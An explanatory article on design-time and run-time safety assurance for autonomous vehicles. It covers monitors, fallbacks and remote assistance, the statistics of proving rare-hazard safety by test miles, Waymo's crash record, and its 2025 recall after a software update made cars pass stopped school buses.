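# Run-time and design-time safety assurance for autonomous systems

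## Checks before release and checks in operation

An autonomous system is a machine, such as a driverless car or a pilotless aircraft, that chooses and carries out its own actions without a person at the controls. Design-time assurance means gathering evidence that the system is safe before release. Its makers analyse what might go wrong, review the design, test it on tracks and in simulators, and for some parts prove mathematically that the behaviour stays within limits. Run-time assurance means checking the system while it operates and changing its action when safety requires it, through automatic monitors, simpler backup controllers or people who can step in. The usual argument for run-time assurance is that some hazards appear only in operation. This can mean several things, which do not all support the same precautions.

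### A pedestrian behind a parked van

When a driverless car passes a line of parked vehicles at 30 km/h (19 mph), a pedestrian may step out from behind a van. Engineers can check much of the car's response months earlier. They can measure how hard it brakes, pull a dummy out from behind a van on a test track, and repeat the scene in simulation with other speeds and gaps. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU, requires a car travelling at up to 60 km/h to avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at walking pace. If the pedestrian comes out from behind an obstruction, the car may hit them because it had no chance to detect them earlier, but it must cut its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h.

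The regulation's braking assumptions, which it applies to road users who cut in front of the car, show why. A car at speed *v* can stop in time if the time to collision, at the moment the obstacle appears, is at least

*t* = *v*/(2β) + ρ + τ/2

where β is the maximum deceleration (6 m/s²), ρ the delay before braking starts (0.1 seconds) and τ the time the brakes take to reach full force (0.3 seconds). At 30 km/h this comes to 0.94 seconds, or just under 8 metres of road. At 20 km/h it is 0.71 seconds and about 4 metres. If the pedestrian appears 5 metres ahead, the slower car stops and the faster one hits them at about 21 km/h, with the same brakes and the same software reaction. Much of the safety in this scene comes from the speed the car was doing before there was anybody to detect.

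Tests before release cannot establish whether someone is behind a van at a given moment or whether the sun is shining into the cameras. The Commission's regulation therefore lists conditions that the car must detect as it drives, including rain, snow, fog, light, lane markings and road type. The car must also diagnose its own faults and anticipate leaving its operating domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it is approved to operate.

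In safety engineering, a hazard is a state or behaviour of the system that can lead to harm, such as a car going too fast to stop within the space that is visibly clear, rather than a pedestrian in its path. *Establishing the Assurance Efficacy of Automated Risk Mitigation Strategies*, by the NASA researchers Neogi, Young and Dill, defines a hazard as leading to an accident only in combination with worst-case surroundings, which is why the same speed does no harm on an empty street. A monitor is a component that watches the system or its surroundings and reports when a stated condition no longer holds. A fallback is the simpler action or controller that takes over when the main one can no longer be trusted. For a road vehicle, the fallback normally ends in a minimal risk condition, the stable state, usually a stop, that the vehicle tries to reach when it cannot continue its trip. *Minimal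 risk condition* (2020), an entry in the vocabulary of the British standards body BSI, gives mechanical breakdown and departure from the operating domain as typical reasons.

A collision similar to the scene with the van happened in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. At about 8:30 in the morning, an unoccupied Waymo driverless taxi struck a 9-year-old who was crossing midblock in a school zone, according to the preliminary page from US crash investigators at the NTSB, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The child had run out from behind a double-parked SUV and, according to Waymo, had minor injuries. Waymo stated in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that by its own model a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14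 mph. The car slowed by roughly 18 km/h, close to the European figure, though the European rule does not apply in California.

Whether that was a success depends on whether one is asking about verification or validation. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) separates verification, which checks whether a system meets its requirements, from validation, which checks whether those requirements match what people need from the system. Waymo's speeds are evidence for verification, and fairly good evidence if the model of the human driver is sound. The US road-safety regulator opened its investigation on the question of validation. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) sets out to establish whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" near an elementary school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and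 several double-parked vehicles nearby. Waymo's comparison puts the imagined human driver in the same situation as the car, so it gives little evidence about whether a careful person would have been driving at 17 mph there.

### Three versions of the claim

Testing before release can miss a hazard that rarely occurs. Engineers may have anticipated the hazard and written a requirement for it, but the combination of events that causes it is so uncommon that the test fleet never meets it. More testing helps in principle, as does simulation that concentrates on rare combinations, but the mileage needed on real roads soon becomes impractical. A run-time monitor can do better because it need not recognise the cause. If it checks only whether the car can still stop in the clear space ahead, it responds the same way whether a child, a dog or a shopping trolley has reduced that space.

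In the second version, nobody wrote the hazard into the requirements. This is a failure of validation, and more test miles are a poor remedy because the car can go through the dangerous situation many times, behave exactly as specified, and pass every test. An automatic monitor has the same limitation, since it checks only stated conditions. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that existing run-time filters for driving concentrate on collisions, the edges of the drivable area and the feasibility of the next manoeuvre. A car that drives smoothly into a street it should have stayed out of may trip none of them. A wider hazard analysis before release helps, involving people who know about schools or fire engines, as does having someone look at what the cars are doing after release and notice that it is wrong. If the investigation in Santa Monica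 does find a fault, it will probably be of this kind, since children outside a school at half past eight are not a rare event.

On the third version, the evidence was good when the engineers gathered it, but something has since changed, such as the software after an update, the road layout, or the habits of other drivers. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It describes the system and its surroundings as they were on a certain date. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes a growing awareness that such static arguments go out of date as operating conditions change. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) notes that even a system that engineers have mathematically proved correct may still fail once conditions depart from the assumptions of the proof.

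*Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, by Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, gives an example of this: an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline along the sea floor and steers round obstacles. Its obstacle detector, pipeline detector and controller are learned components, trained on data. The researchers verified a model of the vehicle, but the pipeline detector was too complex to include, so they assumed that its readings stayed within a fixed error. They also assumed that the vehicle responded to commands roughly as the model predicted. Murky water can break the first assumption and a strong current the second, and the vehicle may then hit an obstacle despite the proof.

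Their remedy is to monitor the assumptions as well as the danger. Each assumption gets its own monitor, which estimates the probability that it still holds, and a logical formula combines the estimates according to which assumptions matter at that moment. For example, the assumption that the detector misses no obstacles matters while it reports nothing, and the assumption that it raises no false alarms matters once it reports something. Because a mission can remain safe after an assumption fails, the combined figure is a lower bound on the probability that the mission is safe, but it can still give early warning. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) makes a similar point, that confidence in the assumptions behind a safety argument may decline before any visible violation. For software changes, the remedy is to repeat the relevant tests and revise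 the safety case with every update.

Of these three versions, only rarity is a limit on testing itself. A better analysis might have supplied a missing requirement, and a change after release does not show any fault in the original tests. The three are easy to confuse because each ends with an unexpected event on the road.

### Three defences and their speeds

Automatic monitors act within milliseconds to seconds. The Commission's regulation divides driving tasks along similar lines, with milliseconds for braking in response to an emerging hazard and seconds for choosing a lane or overtaking. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* criticises earlier methods that could correct a system only at discrete moments, or only by delaying an action. At 30 km/h a car covers more than 80 centimetres in a tenth of a second, and delaying its next command does little good when it needs to brake.

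Human override is a person's power to stop, correct or replace the system's action. Its value depends on whether the person can act in time, and a person supervising the system needs seconds to do so. The European Commission assumes a reaction time of 1.5 seconds for the drivers of other vehicles at junctions. In that time a car at 30 km/h travels 12.5 metres, which is more than the automated car in the example needs to stop. The Commission's figure is for somebody who is already driving. Takeover time, the time from a request to take control until the person acts on the controls, also includes looking up and working out what is going on.

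Who that person is, if there is one, depends on the level of driving automation. The scale comes from the engineering body SAE International, and NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which obliges companies to report crashes, restates it in plain terms:

- At Level 2 the system can steer and control speed at the same time, but the driver must stay fully and continuously engaged.
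- At Level 3 the system does all of the driving in some circumstances, and the driver must be ready to take back control whenever it requests this.
- At Level 4 the system does all of the driving within its operating domain and needs no driver in readiness. Anyone on board is a passenger.

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) makes avoiding crashes part of the automated system's task from Level 3 upwards. At Level 2 the driver remains the safeguard, but good automation weakens that safeguard. The UN rule on driver-assistance systems (text on EUR-Lex) states that the better the system is, the more drivers trust it and the less they supervise it.

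At Level 4, a person elsewhere may still provide remote assistance, which means advising a driverless vehicle without steering or braking it. Under the Commission's regulation, a remote operator may request a stop, or confirm a manoeuvre while the vehicle is standing still, but may not drive. Remote assistance suits a car that has halted in front of a confusing set of traffic cones, but a Level 4 car has to respond to the pedestrian behind the van without human help.

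Field monitoring, the operator's collection and review of data from deployed systems to find faults, takes days to months, including the repair that follows. Under the NHTSA order, a company has five days to report a crash in which a vehicle strikes a pedestrian or cyclist, somebody dies or goes to hospital, or an airbag deploys. For automated-vehicle crashes with only property damage, the deadline is the fifteenth of the month after the company learns of the crash. Waymo contacted NHTSA on the day of the Santa Monica crash and filed the required report on 28 January, and the agency opened an investigation that day covering an estimated 3,067 vehicles. If an investigation finds a defect, the outcome may be a safety recall, which is a formal notice to the regulator that the product has a safety defect. Companies often repair such defects with a software update. Field monitoring can't protect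 the first person the car hits, but it can lead to repairs in every vehicle with the same fault. It is also the only one of the three defences that can add a requirement nobody had thought of. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the global rules a UN forum adopted in June 2026 require manufacturers of driverless vehicles to monitor and report real-world performance continuously.

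### Why run-time checks still depend on design

A serious objection to treating run-time assurance as an alternative to work before release is that engineers must design, review and test the monitor and the fallback before the vehicle goes anywhere. According to Neogi and colleagues, they must be able to state clearly the property they want monitored, keep the monitor independent of the system it watches, and demonstrate that it detects violations correctly. They must assure the monitor by conventional means, and to a higher level than the system it watches. They also need a fallback with its own assurance, and the monitor and fallback together must always keep the system out of an unsafe state or bring it back from one. The handover needs attention too, because an abrupt switch between controllers can create a new hazard. All of this is design-time work, and if the makers cannot do it for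 the main system, there may be reason to doubt that they can do it for the monitor.

There is much less to check in a run-time monitor than in the main controller. Hobbs and colleagues argue that the monitor need only consider whether the system stays within safe limits, not comfort, efficiency or progress towards the destination. Verifying it therefore gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex, and engineers need not repeat the work each time they change that controller, which is particularly useful for software that changes every few weeks. But they also say that run-time assurance should add to confidence in the main controller, not substitute for it, and that guarantees derived from a model no longer hold when the real system departs significantly from the model.

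The reply is weaker for street driving. An aircraft's monitor can use a stored map of the ground because the ground does not move, but a car's monitor can detect a child only through sensors and a detector. If it shares that detector with the main controller, both will miss any child the detector misses. Ruchkin and colleagues note more generally that advanced safety monitors rely on the same models of perception and motion that engineers are trying to validate. A separate sensor or a second detector reduces the overlap, but the second detector is very likely a learned component too, and how far anyone should trust it depends on how thoroughly its makers tested it before release.

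## How much testing a rare hazard requires

How thoroughly engineers can test a detector, or a whole car, before release is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a car has the same small probability *p* of a failure in every mile, whatever happened in the miles before. The chance that it covers *n* miles without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is very nearly exp(−*pn*). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *p*, the developer needs a failure-free run so long that a car failing at rate *p* would get through it by luck only 5% of the time. Setting exp(−*pn*) equal to 0.05 gives

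*n* = −ln(0.05)/*p* ≈ 3/*p*

To show with 95% confidence that a car averages at least a million miles between failures, testers must drive it about three million miles without one. A car that fails more often than once per million miles would pass this test at most about 5% of the time. This does not mean that a car that passes has a 95% chance of being good enough, since that also depends on what there was reason to believe about the car before the test.

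### Road deaths and flight hours

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied the rule to driving. American roads saw 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. By the same reasoning, one death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

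A clean run only puts an upper limit on the rate. Kalra and Paddock also worked out how far a fleet must drive to measure its rate or to show that it is safer than human drivers. All their figures are for 95% confidence, and those in the last row also give an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement.

| Purpose of the test | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
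|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Measure the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The test requires 11 billion miles because deaths are rare. Over that distance, human drivers would be involved in about 124 deaths, and a fleet that was 20% safer would be involved in about 99. Chance alone commonly moves a count of 99 up or down by about ten, and over a much shorter distance it would obscure the difference. Establishing an improvement of only 5% would take 215 billion miles.

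These calculations assume that the fleet's failure rate stays the same throughout the test. Kalra and Paddock also treat the human rate as exact and fixed, which they acknowledge makes their results optimistic. One year's deaths give only an estimate of the underlying rate, which has also changed over time. In 1994 it was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles.

Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, suggested counting crashes instead of deaths. Seat belts and airbags will still keep many crashes from becoming fatal, whoever is driving, and about a million miles would be enough to compare crash rates. This is a sensible way to get an early answer, but using it to draw conclusions about deaths means assuming that automated cars have the same mix of crashes as human drivers, and they probably don't. Waymo estimates that its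 cars have 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes.

Aviation has a harder target, customarily no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours for each of an airliner's most critical systems. By the failure-free rule, demonstrating this would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or 1,000 aircraft in the air continuously for some 340 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that the limit is not excessive, since it still allows roughly a one-in-ten chance that a given system will fail catastrophically somewhere in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. They also note that the official limit excluded software faults. The certification guidance for software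 called for good development practice but set no failure rate, because the committee that wrote it found no method of estimating one that it could trust.

### Two results from 1993

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli examined whether anything could shorten such a test. They treat a program as a black box that receives inputs at a steady rate and has the same small probability of getting each one wrong. Their target is a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a 10-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than the hourly figure and requires an average of 10 billion hours between failures. Even with 10,000 copies running in parallel, the expected wait for a single failure is 114 years, and they note that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies. The constant failure probability is a simplification,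 but dropping it would make the problem harder because testers would have to estimate a separate rate for each stage of the flight.

Developers repair each fault they find, which makes the program more reliable. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from this improvement using data from an earlier experiment, in which one program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend had continued perfectly, the program would have reached the target after 23 repairs, but the 23rd fault alone would have taken about 340,000 years to appear.

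Butler and Finelli's treatment of redundancy matters more for run-time assurance. Suppose three teams write the same program separately, and the system follows the majority vote. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict. For very reliable programs, testing cannot establish whether failures are independent. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, a century of testing would probably show no joint failure, even though joint failures were several hundred times as frequent as the independence calculation implied. Multiplying the failure rate of a car's main controller by that of its monitor can likewise understate the risk that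 both fail, because both may miss the same pedestrian.

Littlewood and Strigini ask how likely the next stretch of operation is to be free of failures, given that the last one was. For an observer with no prior opinion about the failure rate, the chance of getting through a further time *t* after a failure-free time *t*₀ is

*t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*)

If *t* equals *t*₀, this is one half. By this calculation, a fleet that had driven 275 million miles without a death would have an even chance of at least one death in the next 275 million. This is consistent with the 95% rule because a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would average three deaths over that distance. A run without deaths is therefore evidence that the fleet is safer than human drivers, but it is weak evidence of how much safer.

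The formula again requires a constant rate and test conditions that resemble real use. It also requires that nobody change the program during the test. This is a serious restriction because a repair may introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how bad that fault might be. Littlewood and Strigini could see no way to regain full confidence after a repair except to run the program for a long time again. They also explain that repairs bring diminishing returns because developers find and remove the faults that cause frequent failures early, leaving those that rarely cause one. In data from some large software systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error roughly once in 5,000 years of running.

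### Many hazards, each very rare

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, turned this last observation into an argument about cars. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) compares two cars that each meet a dangerous surprise once per million miles on average. Developers test both cars for a billion miles and repair each fault when it first appears.

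The first car can encounter 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring on average once per 100 million miles. Each kind is expected to occur ten times during the test, and the chance that a given kind never occurs is exp(−10), or about 1 in 22,000. If the repairs work, practically no surprises remain at the end of the test.

The second car has 100,000 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 billion miles, so the total rate is again one per million miles. But the chance that a given kind appears during the test is only about 1%. The developers find and repair roughly 1,000 faults, leaving about 99,000. The average distance between surprises rises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

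Nobody knows how closely real roads resemble the second case. Koopman's slides put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution", the term for a large total risk spread over many rare events, and their figures are illustrative rather than measured. An operator can get some indication from its own incidents. If it fixes problems promptly, new kinds of incident should eventually stop appearing in the first case and keep appearing at about the same rate in the second.

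The amount of testing required also depends on what counts as one kind of surprise. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) accepts that generalising from observed data to whole classes of unusual situation will help. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman describes an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data had included neither rain nor roadworks. Adding yellow clothing to the training data could fix the problem for both raincoats and construction workers' vests. If repairs were that broad, 100,000 rare cases might reduce to a manageable number of classes. Koopman is sceptical, partly because retraining does not always work. For example, a school district tried to help Waymo teach its cars to stop for school buses, but the effort failed.

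The argument correctly puts a limit on how far repairs can lower the rate of surprises, but that rate may have been low to begin with. The argument also strengthens the case for run-time monitors that do not need to identify the cause of a danger.

### Getting by with fewer miles

Most miles are uneventful, so a simulator can reduce the testing required by leaving them out. Suppose a child runs out at close range once per million miles. The simulator can make this happen every hundred miles, and the engineers count each resulting crash as one ten-thousandth of a crash. This weighting is mathematically sound, and it can reduce the simulated miles needed for that hazard by a factor approaching 10,000. Feng and colleagues published a method of this general type, which concentrates simulation on dangerous events, in *Nature* in 2023.

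The engineers must know how often the event happens on real roads. If children run out ten times as often as they assumed, the estimate will be ten times too low, and further simulation will not correct it. The simulated child, sensors and other drivers must also behave like real ones. A hazard that nobody put into the simulator contributes nothing to the estimate, so the method works much better on anticipated rare events than on Koopman's 100,000 surprises. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) add that a program that has passed a set of tests after repairs is free only of the faults those tests can find, so it may still fail in slightly different situations.

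Butler and Finelli also considered faster testing and found that it made their target practical only for systems that handle inputs infrequently. If each test took a tenth of a second, a program that handles one input a day could reach the target in 1.3 years, but a flight controller that handles ten inputs a second would need more than a million years. Cheap parallel computing has since made running time less of an obstacle, but it has not made the test inputs more realistic.

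Another reply is to count evidence from before the test drive. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) starts from the premise that experts can rarely be certain of a safety claim, and treats their degree of confidence as part of the claim. Conservative Bayesian methods combine this partial belief with test results, and make the least favourable assumption about whatever the experts have not specified.

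A simple version shows how much this can save. Say the engineers are 90% confident, from design reviews and simulation, that their car's death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate *p*. The least favourable reading puts that 90% at exactly a tenth of *p*, and the other 10% just above *p*, because a much worse car would soon give itself away. After *n* miles without a death, the odds that the car is no worse than human drivers are at least

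(0.9/0.1) × exp(0.9*pn*)

The engineers reach 95% confidence, or odds of 19 to 1, after 76 million miles, compared with 275 million under the failure-free rule. If they start out only 50% confident, they need 300 million miles, which is more than the failure-free rule requires.

The argument therefore depends on where the 90% comes from. The obvious source is a good record with earlier products, for which Littlewood and Strigini give a formula. If a development method has succeeded *k* times out of *k*, and there was no prior reason to trust or distrust it, the probability that it succeeds next time is (*k* + 1)/(*k* + 2). Reaching 90% takes eight successes in a row, on products similar enough to count. Each success would be a product that had met the same demanding target, and showing that it had would itself have required driving the miles.

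Formal proof avoids statistics for the part of a system it covers. Littlewood and Strigini saw two difficulties. Proofs may contain errors, which they expected better techniques to reduce, and computer checking has since reduced them considerably. The harder difficulty is that a proof concerns a mathematical description of the product and its surroundings, and the description may be wrong. For example, engineers can prove that a car will always keep enough distance to stop if its sensors report every obstacle within a stated error, but they can't prove that the sensors will do so, because nobody has a mathematical definition of a pedestrian. Koopman's 2018 slides on self-driving cars list a validation method for the control software and for the planning software, but only question marks for perception based on machine learning. The underwater vehicle in the previous section had the same gap,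 which its designers filled with an assumption and a monitor. Proof is still useful because engineers can then concentrate their testing on the assumption about the sensors.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

When Kalra and Paddock wrote their paper, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. By the end of June 2026, its successor Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company finds that its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes, regardless of fault, than human drivers in the same cities. Its rates imply about 180 such crashes, compared with about 1,020 for human drivers over the same distance.

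Luck cannot explain a gap of that size, and the choice of benchmark probably can't either. Waymo adjusts the human figures for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and raises them to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. Without the second adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of roughly 50 million miles that found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. However, the result applies only to the kind of driving that Waymo did. The human benchmarks leave out freeways, and Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that the cars stay on urban roads the company has mapped in advance.

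For deaths the position is quite different. Waymo counts them together with serious injuries, and finds 95% fewer crashes in the combined category, or about 3 where human drivers would have had 58. Even allowing for chance in so small a count, the reduction is probably at least 85%. But most serious injuries are not fatal. At the national rate of 2013, human drivers would have been involved in about three deaths over 271 million miles. Even a record with no deaths at all would fall just short of the 275 million miles that the failure-free rule requires, and that distance would show no more than parity. To show in the same way that the cars had 80% fewer deaths, Waymo would need nearly 1.4 billion miles without one. (The national rate is itself a rough standard for city streets.)

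This partly settles a dispute from late 2025, when Waymo had about 100 million miles. Jonathan Slotkin argued in the *New York Times* that the results resembled those of a clinical trial that doctors stop early because the treatment plainly works. CleanTechnica's *Why Autonomous Vehicles Need Billions of Miles* (2025) argued for waiting. Slotkin's comparison is fair for injuries, where 100 million miles had already shown a large and clear difference. Billions of miles is the right order of magnitude for deaths. Waymo's total grew by about 50 million miles between March and June 2026. At that pace, reaching the 11 billion miles in Kalra and Paddock's table would take more than 50 years, so regulators will have to decide about deployment before the proof is complete.

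An overall rate is also a poor way to find a particular rare hazard. A fault that injured somebody once per 100 million miles would have added two or three crashes to Waymo's total of about 180, too few to notice. A fault that made a car break the law without hurting anyone, such as by passing a stopped school bus, would not have appeared in the injury figures. Finding such faults requires examining individual incidents.

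*Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Koopman, 2025) lists software updates first among the threats to calculations like RAND's, because each update may invalidate earlier driving experience. Changes in the surroundings may do the same. In Center for Auto Safety's *Start your own robo-taxi company with Phil Koopman*, Koopman says that if a company with 300 million miles and no deaths made a change yesterday that left its cars a tenth as safe as a human driver, there would be no way to know.

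That is too pessimistic about a change that makes the driving worse in general. Waymo's cars drive about 4 million miles a week and have two or three injury crashes in that distance, where human drivers would have about 15. Cars ten times as dangerous as human drivers would have about 150, and the company would notice within a day or two. A release that doubled Waymo's own rate would be much harder to detect. Five crashes in a week instead of three could easily be chance, so it might take a couple of months to be sure.

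Koopman's worry is more justified for a fault that appears only in one rare situation. To count the old miles as evidence that the new release handles that situation, engineers must argue from the design and repeated tests that the update did not change the relevant behaviour. If the cars meet the situation once per 100 million miles, the first encounter will come, on average, about 25 weeks after the release. With weekly updates, the cars would by then be running software about two dozen versions newer, which might still contain the fault.

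## Waymo and school buses: a fault that appeared after a software update

A Waymo software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the company's cars predicted what other road users would do. Within weeks, some of the cars were driving past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. The cars had driven more than 100 million miles before the release, but those miles could not have revealed a fault in the new software.

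An American school bus at a stop flashes red lights and extends a stop arm, which is a stop sign mounted on its left side. In Texas, where most of the known incidents happened, drivers must stop and wait until the signals are off. The danger is much the same as with the parked van in the first section, because the bus may hide a child crossing in front of it until the last moment. In one incident in Austin, a driverless car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

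### How the two features combined

Waymo explained the mechanism in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company's recall notice. Its cars already had features to keep them from holding up priority vehicles, a group that includes public buses and school buses. This is useful when, say, a city bus is trying to pull out and the car is sitting across its path. According to Waymo, these features had not made cars drive past stopped school buses before the August release. With the new prediction method, the sequence was roughly this:

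1. The car recognised a school bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out, and stopped or began to stop.
2. While it was yielding, the software estimated what the bus and other vehicles nearby intended to do.
3. In some cases it concluded from these estimates that the car might be in the way of the bus or of another priority vehicle.
4. The car drove on to clear the way, although the bus was still showing its signals.

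The car had detected the bus and begun to respond correctly, but the software wrongly gave the rule to move when blocking a bus priority over the rule to stay stopped for a stop arm. Before August this conflict apparently did not arise, because the older predictions did not cause the software to classify the car as obstructing a bus it was waiting for.

Separate reviews could easily miss this fault. A reviewer of the priority feature would check that the car gets out of the way when it is blocking another vehicle, and it did. A reviewer of the prediction method would compare its forecasts with what the other vehicles went on to do, and the new method might even have done better, since the driver of a school bus at a stop does intend to drive on soon. The fault came from how another part of the software used the forecast. Reviewing every pair of features by hand would be impractical because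 50 features make 1,225 pairs.

### Would a test have caught it?

Engineers can check for conflicts between features that they don't yet know about by running the complete software through a scene with a stopped school bus and checking that the car does not pass while the stop arm is out. This would expose any conflict that makes the car pass the bus in that scene, whichever features were responsible.

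The test would have had to continue after the car stopped, though, because otherwise a car that was about to set off again would have passed. It would also have needed many variants of the scene, because the fault appeared only in certain circumstances. If the car wrongly drove on in one encounter out of 100, then by the rule in the previous section, engineers would need about 300 varied encounters for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. A simulator can easily run that many, but the simulated traffic would have to be realistic enough to trigger the fault.

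Finding the fault through test driving would have been much slower. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations for this behaviour over about seven weeks, while its fleet was driving about two million miles a week. At that rate of one citation per 1.2 million miles, a test fleet would have needed to drive about 3.6 million miles on the new release for a 95% chance of encountering one such event. The true rate was higher because not every event led to a citation, but a fleet testing the release during the summer holidays would have encountered hardly any school buses.

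A well-designed test of the whole system would probably have caught the fault before release. Waymo did not say in the recall report which tests the release had passed. In a letter of 3 December, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked the company for its tests and simulations of the behaviour. It also asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which is needed to turn a count of incidents into a rate.

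The update may not explain all the violations. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* reports a school district count that begins in the first week of classes in August, about a month before Waymo deployed the release widely. In Atlanta, the nine violations that Education Week (2026) reports go back to May. Any violations before 20 August must have had another cause. Koopman argues in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the behaviour is awkward for Waymo whether or not it was new. If it was new, the earlier safe miles had not predicted it, which is his usual warning about updates. Otherwise, Waymo either had not noticed it or had not dealt with it.

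A run-time monitor could have helped guard against the failure mechanism described in the recall report. The rule is simple, since the car must not pass a school bus while its signals are on, and the car had already detected the bus. Waymo's repair changed the main software to prioritize staying stopped for a school bus over getting out of another vehicle's way. A separate monitor would have enforced the same rule even if a later release changed the predictions. But it would still have needed to detect whether the signals were on, which was the deciding issue in at least one later incident.

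### Eight weeks from the first event to the repair

On 22 September 2025 a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo's field monitoring detected the event, and the company later identified it as the first known case of the fault. In October its engineers investigated a rising rate of such events, found the cause and wrote a correction. On 30 October a safety committee decided to release the correction ahead of the normal schedule, and Waymo installed it across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December a second internal board decided to issue a recall. Waymo filed the recall on 10 December for 3,067 driving systems, all of which already had the new software. The 12 citations date from 25 September to 14 November, and Waymo reported no collisions.

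Waymo repaired the last car 56 days after the first known event. At its rate that autumn, the fleet would have driven about 16 million miles in that time. Waymo spent 38 days recognising the pattern and preparing the correction, and the other 18 validating and installing it.

NHTSA learned of the problem from a media report about an incident in Atlanta, also on 22 September. A Waymo car came out of a side street to the right of a stopped school bus, halted, and then drove round the front of it. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (NHTSA, 2025) records that the car passed close to students who were getting off, then went down the other side of the bus past the stop arm. The agency opened an investigation on 17 October. According to *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin* (Korosec, 2025), Waymo explained the Atlanta event differently, saying the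 car could not see the lights or the stop sign. If so, it was a failure of perception, and the correction to the car's priorities would not have prevented it.

Koopman points out that most of the reports came from Austin because the school buses there carry cameras that record passing vehicles. In Atlanta, someone had to see it happen. Field monitoring based mainly on collisions and hard braking has trouble detecting these events, because a car that passes a bus smoothly causes neither. The buses' cameras were in effect an independent monitor, since Waymo had not designed them and they did not rely on its software's assumptions about how the car should behave.

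A company can also narrow the operating domain before it knows the cause of a fault. The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school. In an email on 24 November, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office asked whether the company had done so or planned to. Waymo refused, and a district official told FOX 7 Austin that the company disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk. Koopman suggests that Waymo could instead have put safety drivers in the cars, or used the online apps that track school buses to steer the cars away from them.

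Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo defended continuing to operate by saying its new software handled school buses better than human drivers do. Koopman's rough estimate is that the cars' record was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing how many stopped buses the cars encountered. Whatever the rate, human drivers and Waymo cars differ in what happens after a ticket. Koopman cites a figure from Austin's camera programme that only 2% of ticketed drivers offend again, whereas a ticket for one Waymo car has no effect on the next one until engineers change the software.

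The district also told NHTSA of five incidents in November after Waymo said it had updated the software. Some of these may have involved cars still waiting for the update, which did not reach the whole fleet until 17 November. Another incident occurred on 1 December, two weeks after that date. The district took it as proof that the changes had not solved the problem, according to a Reuters report reproduced in the AI Incident Database.

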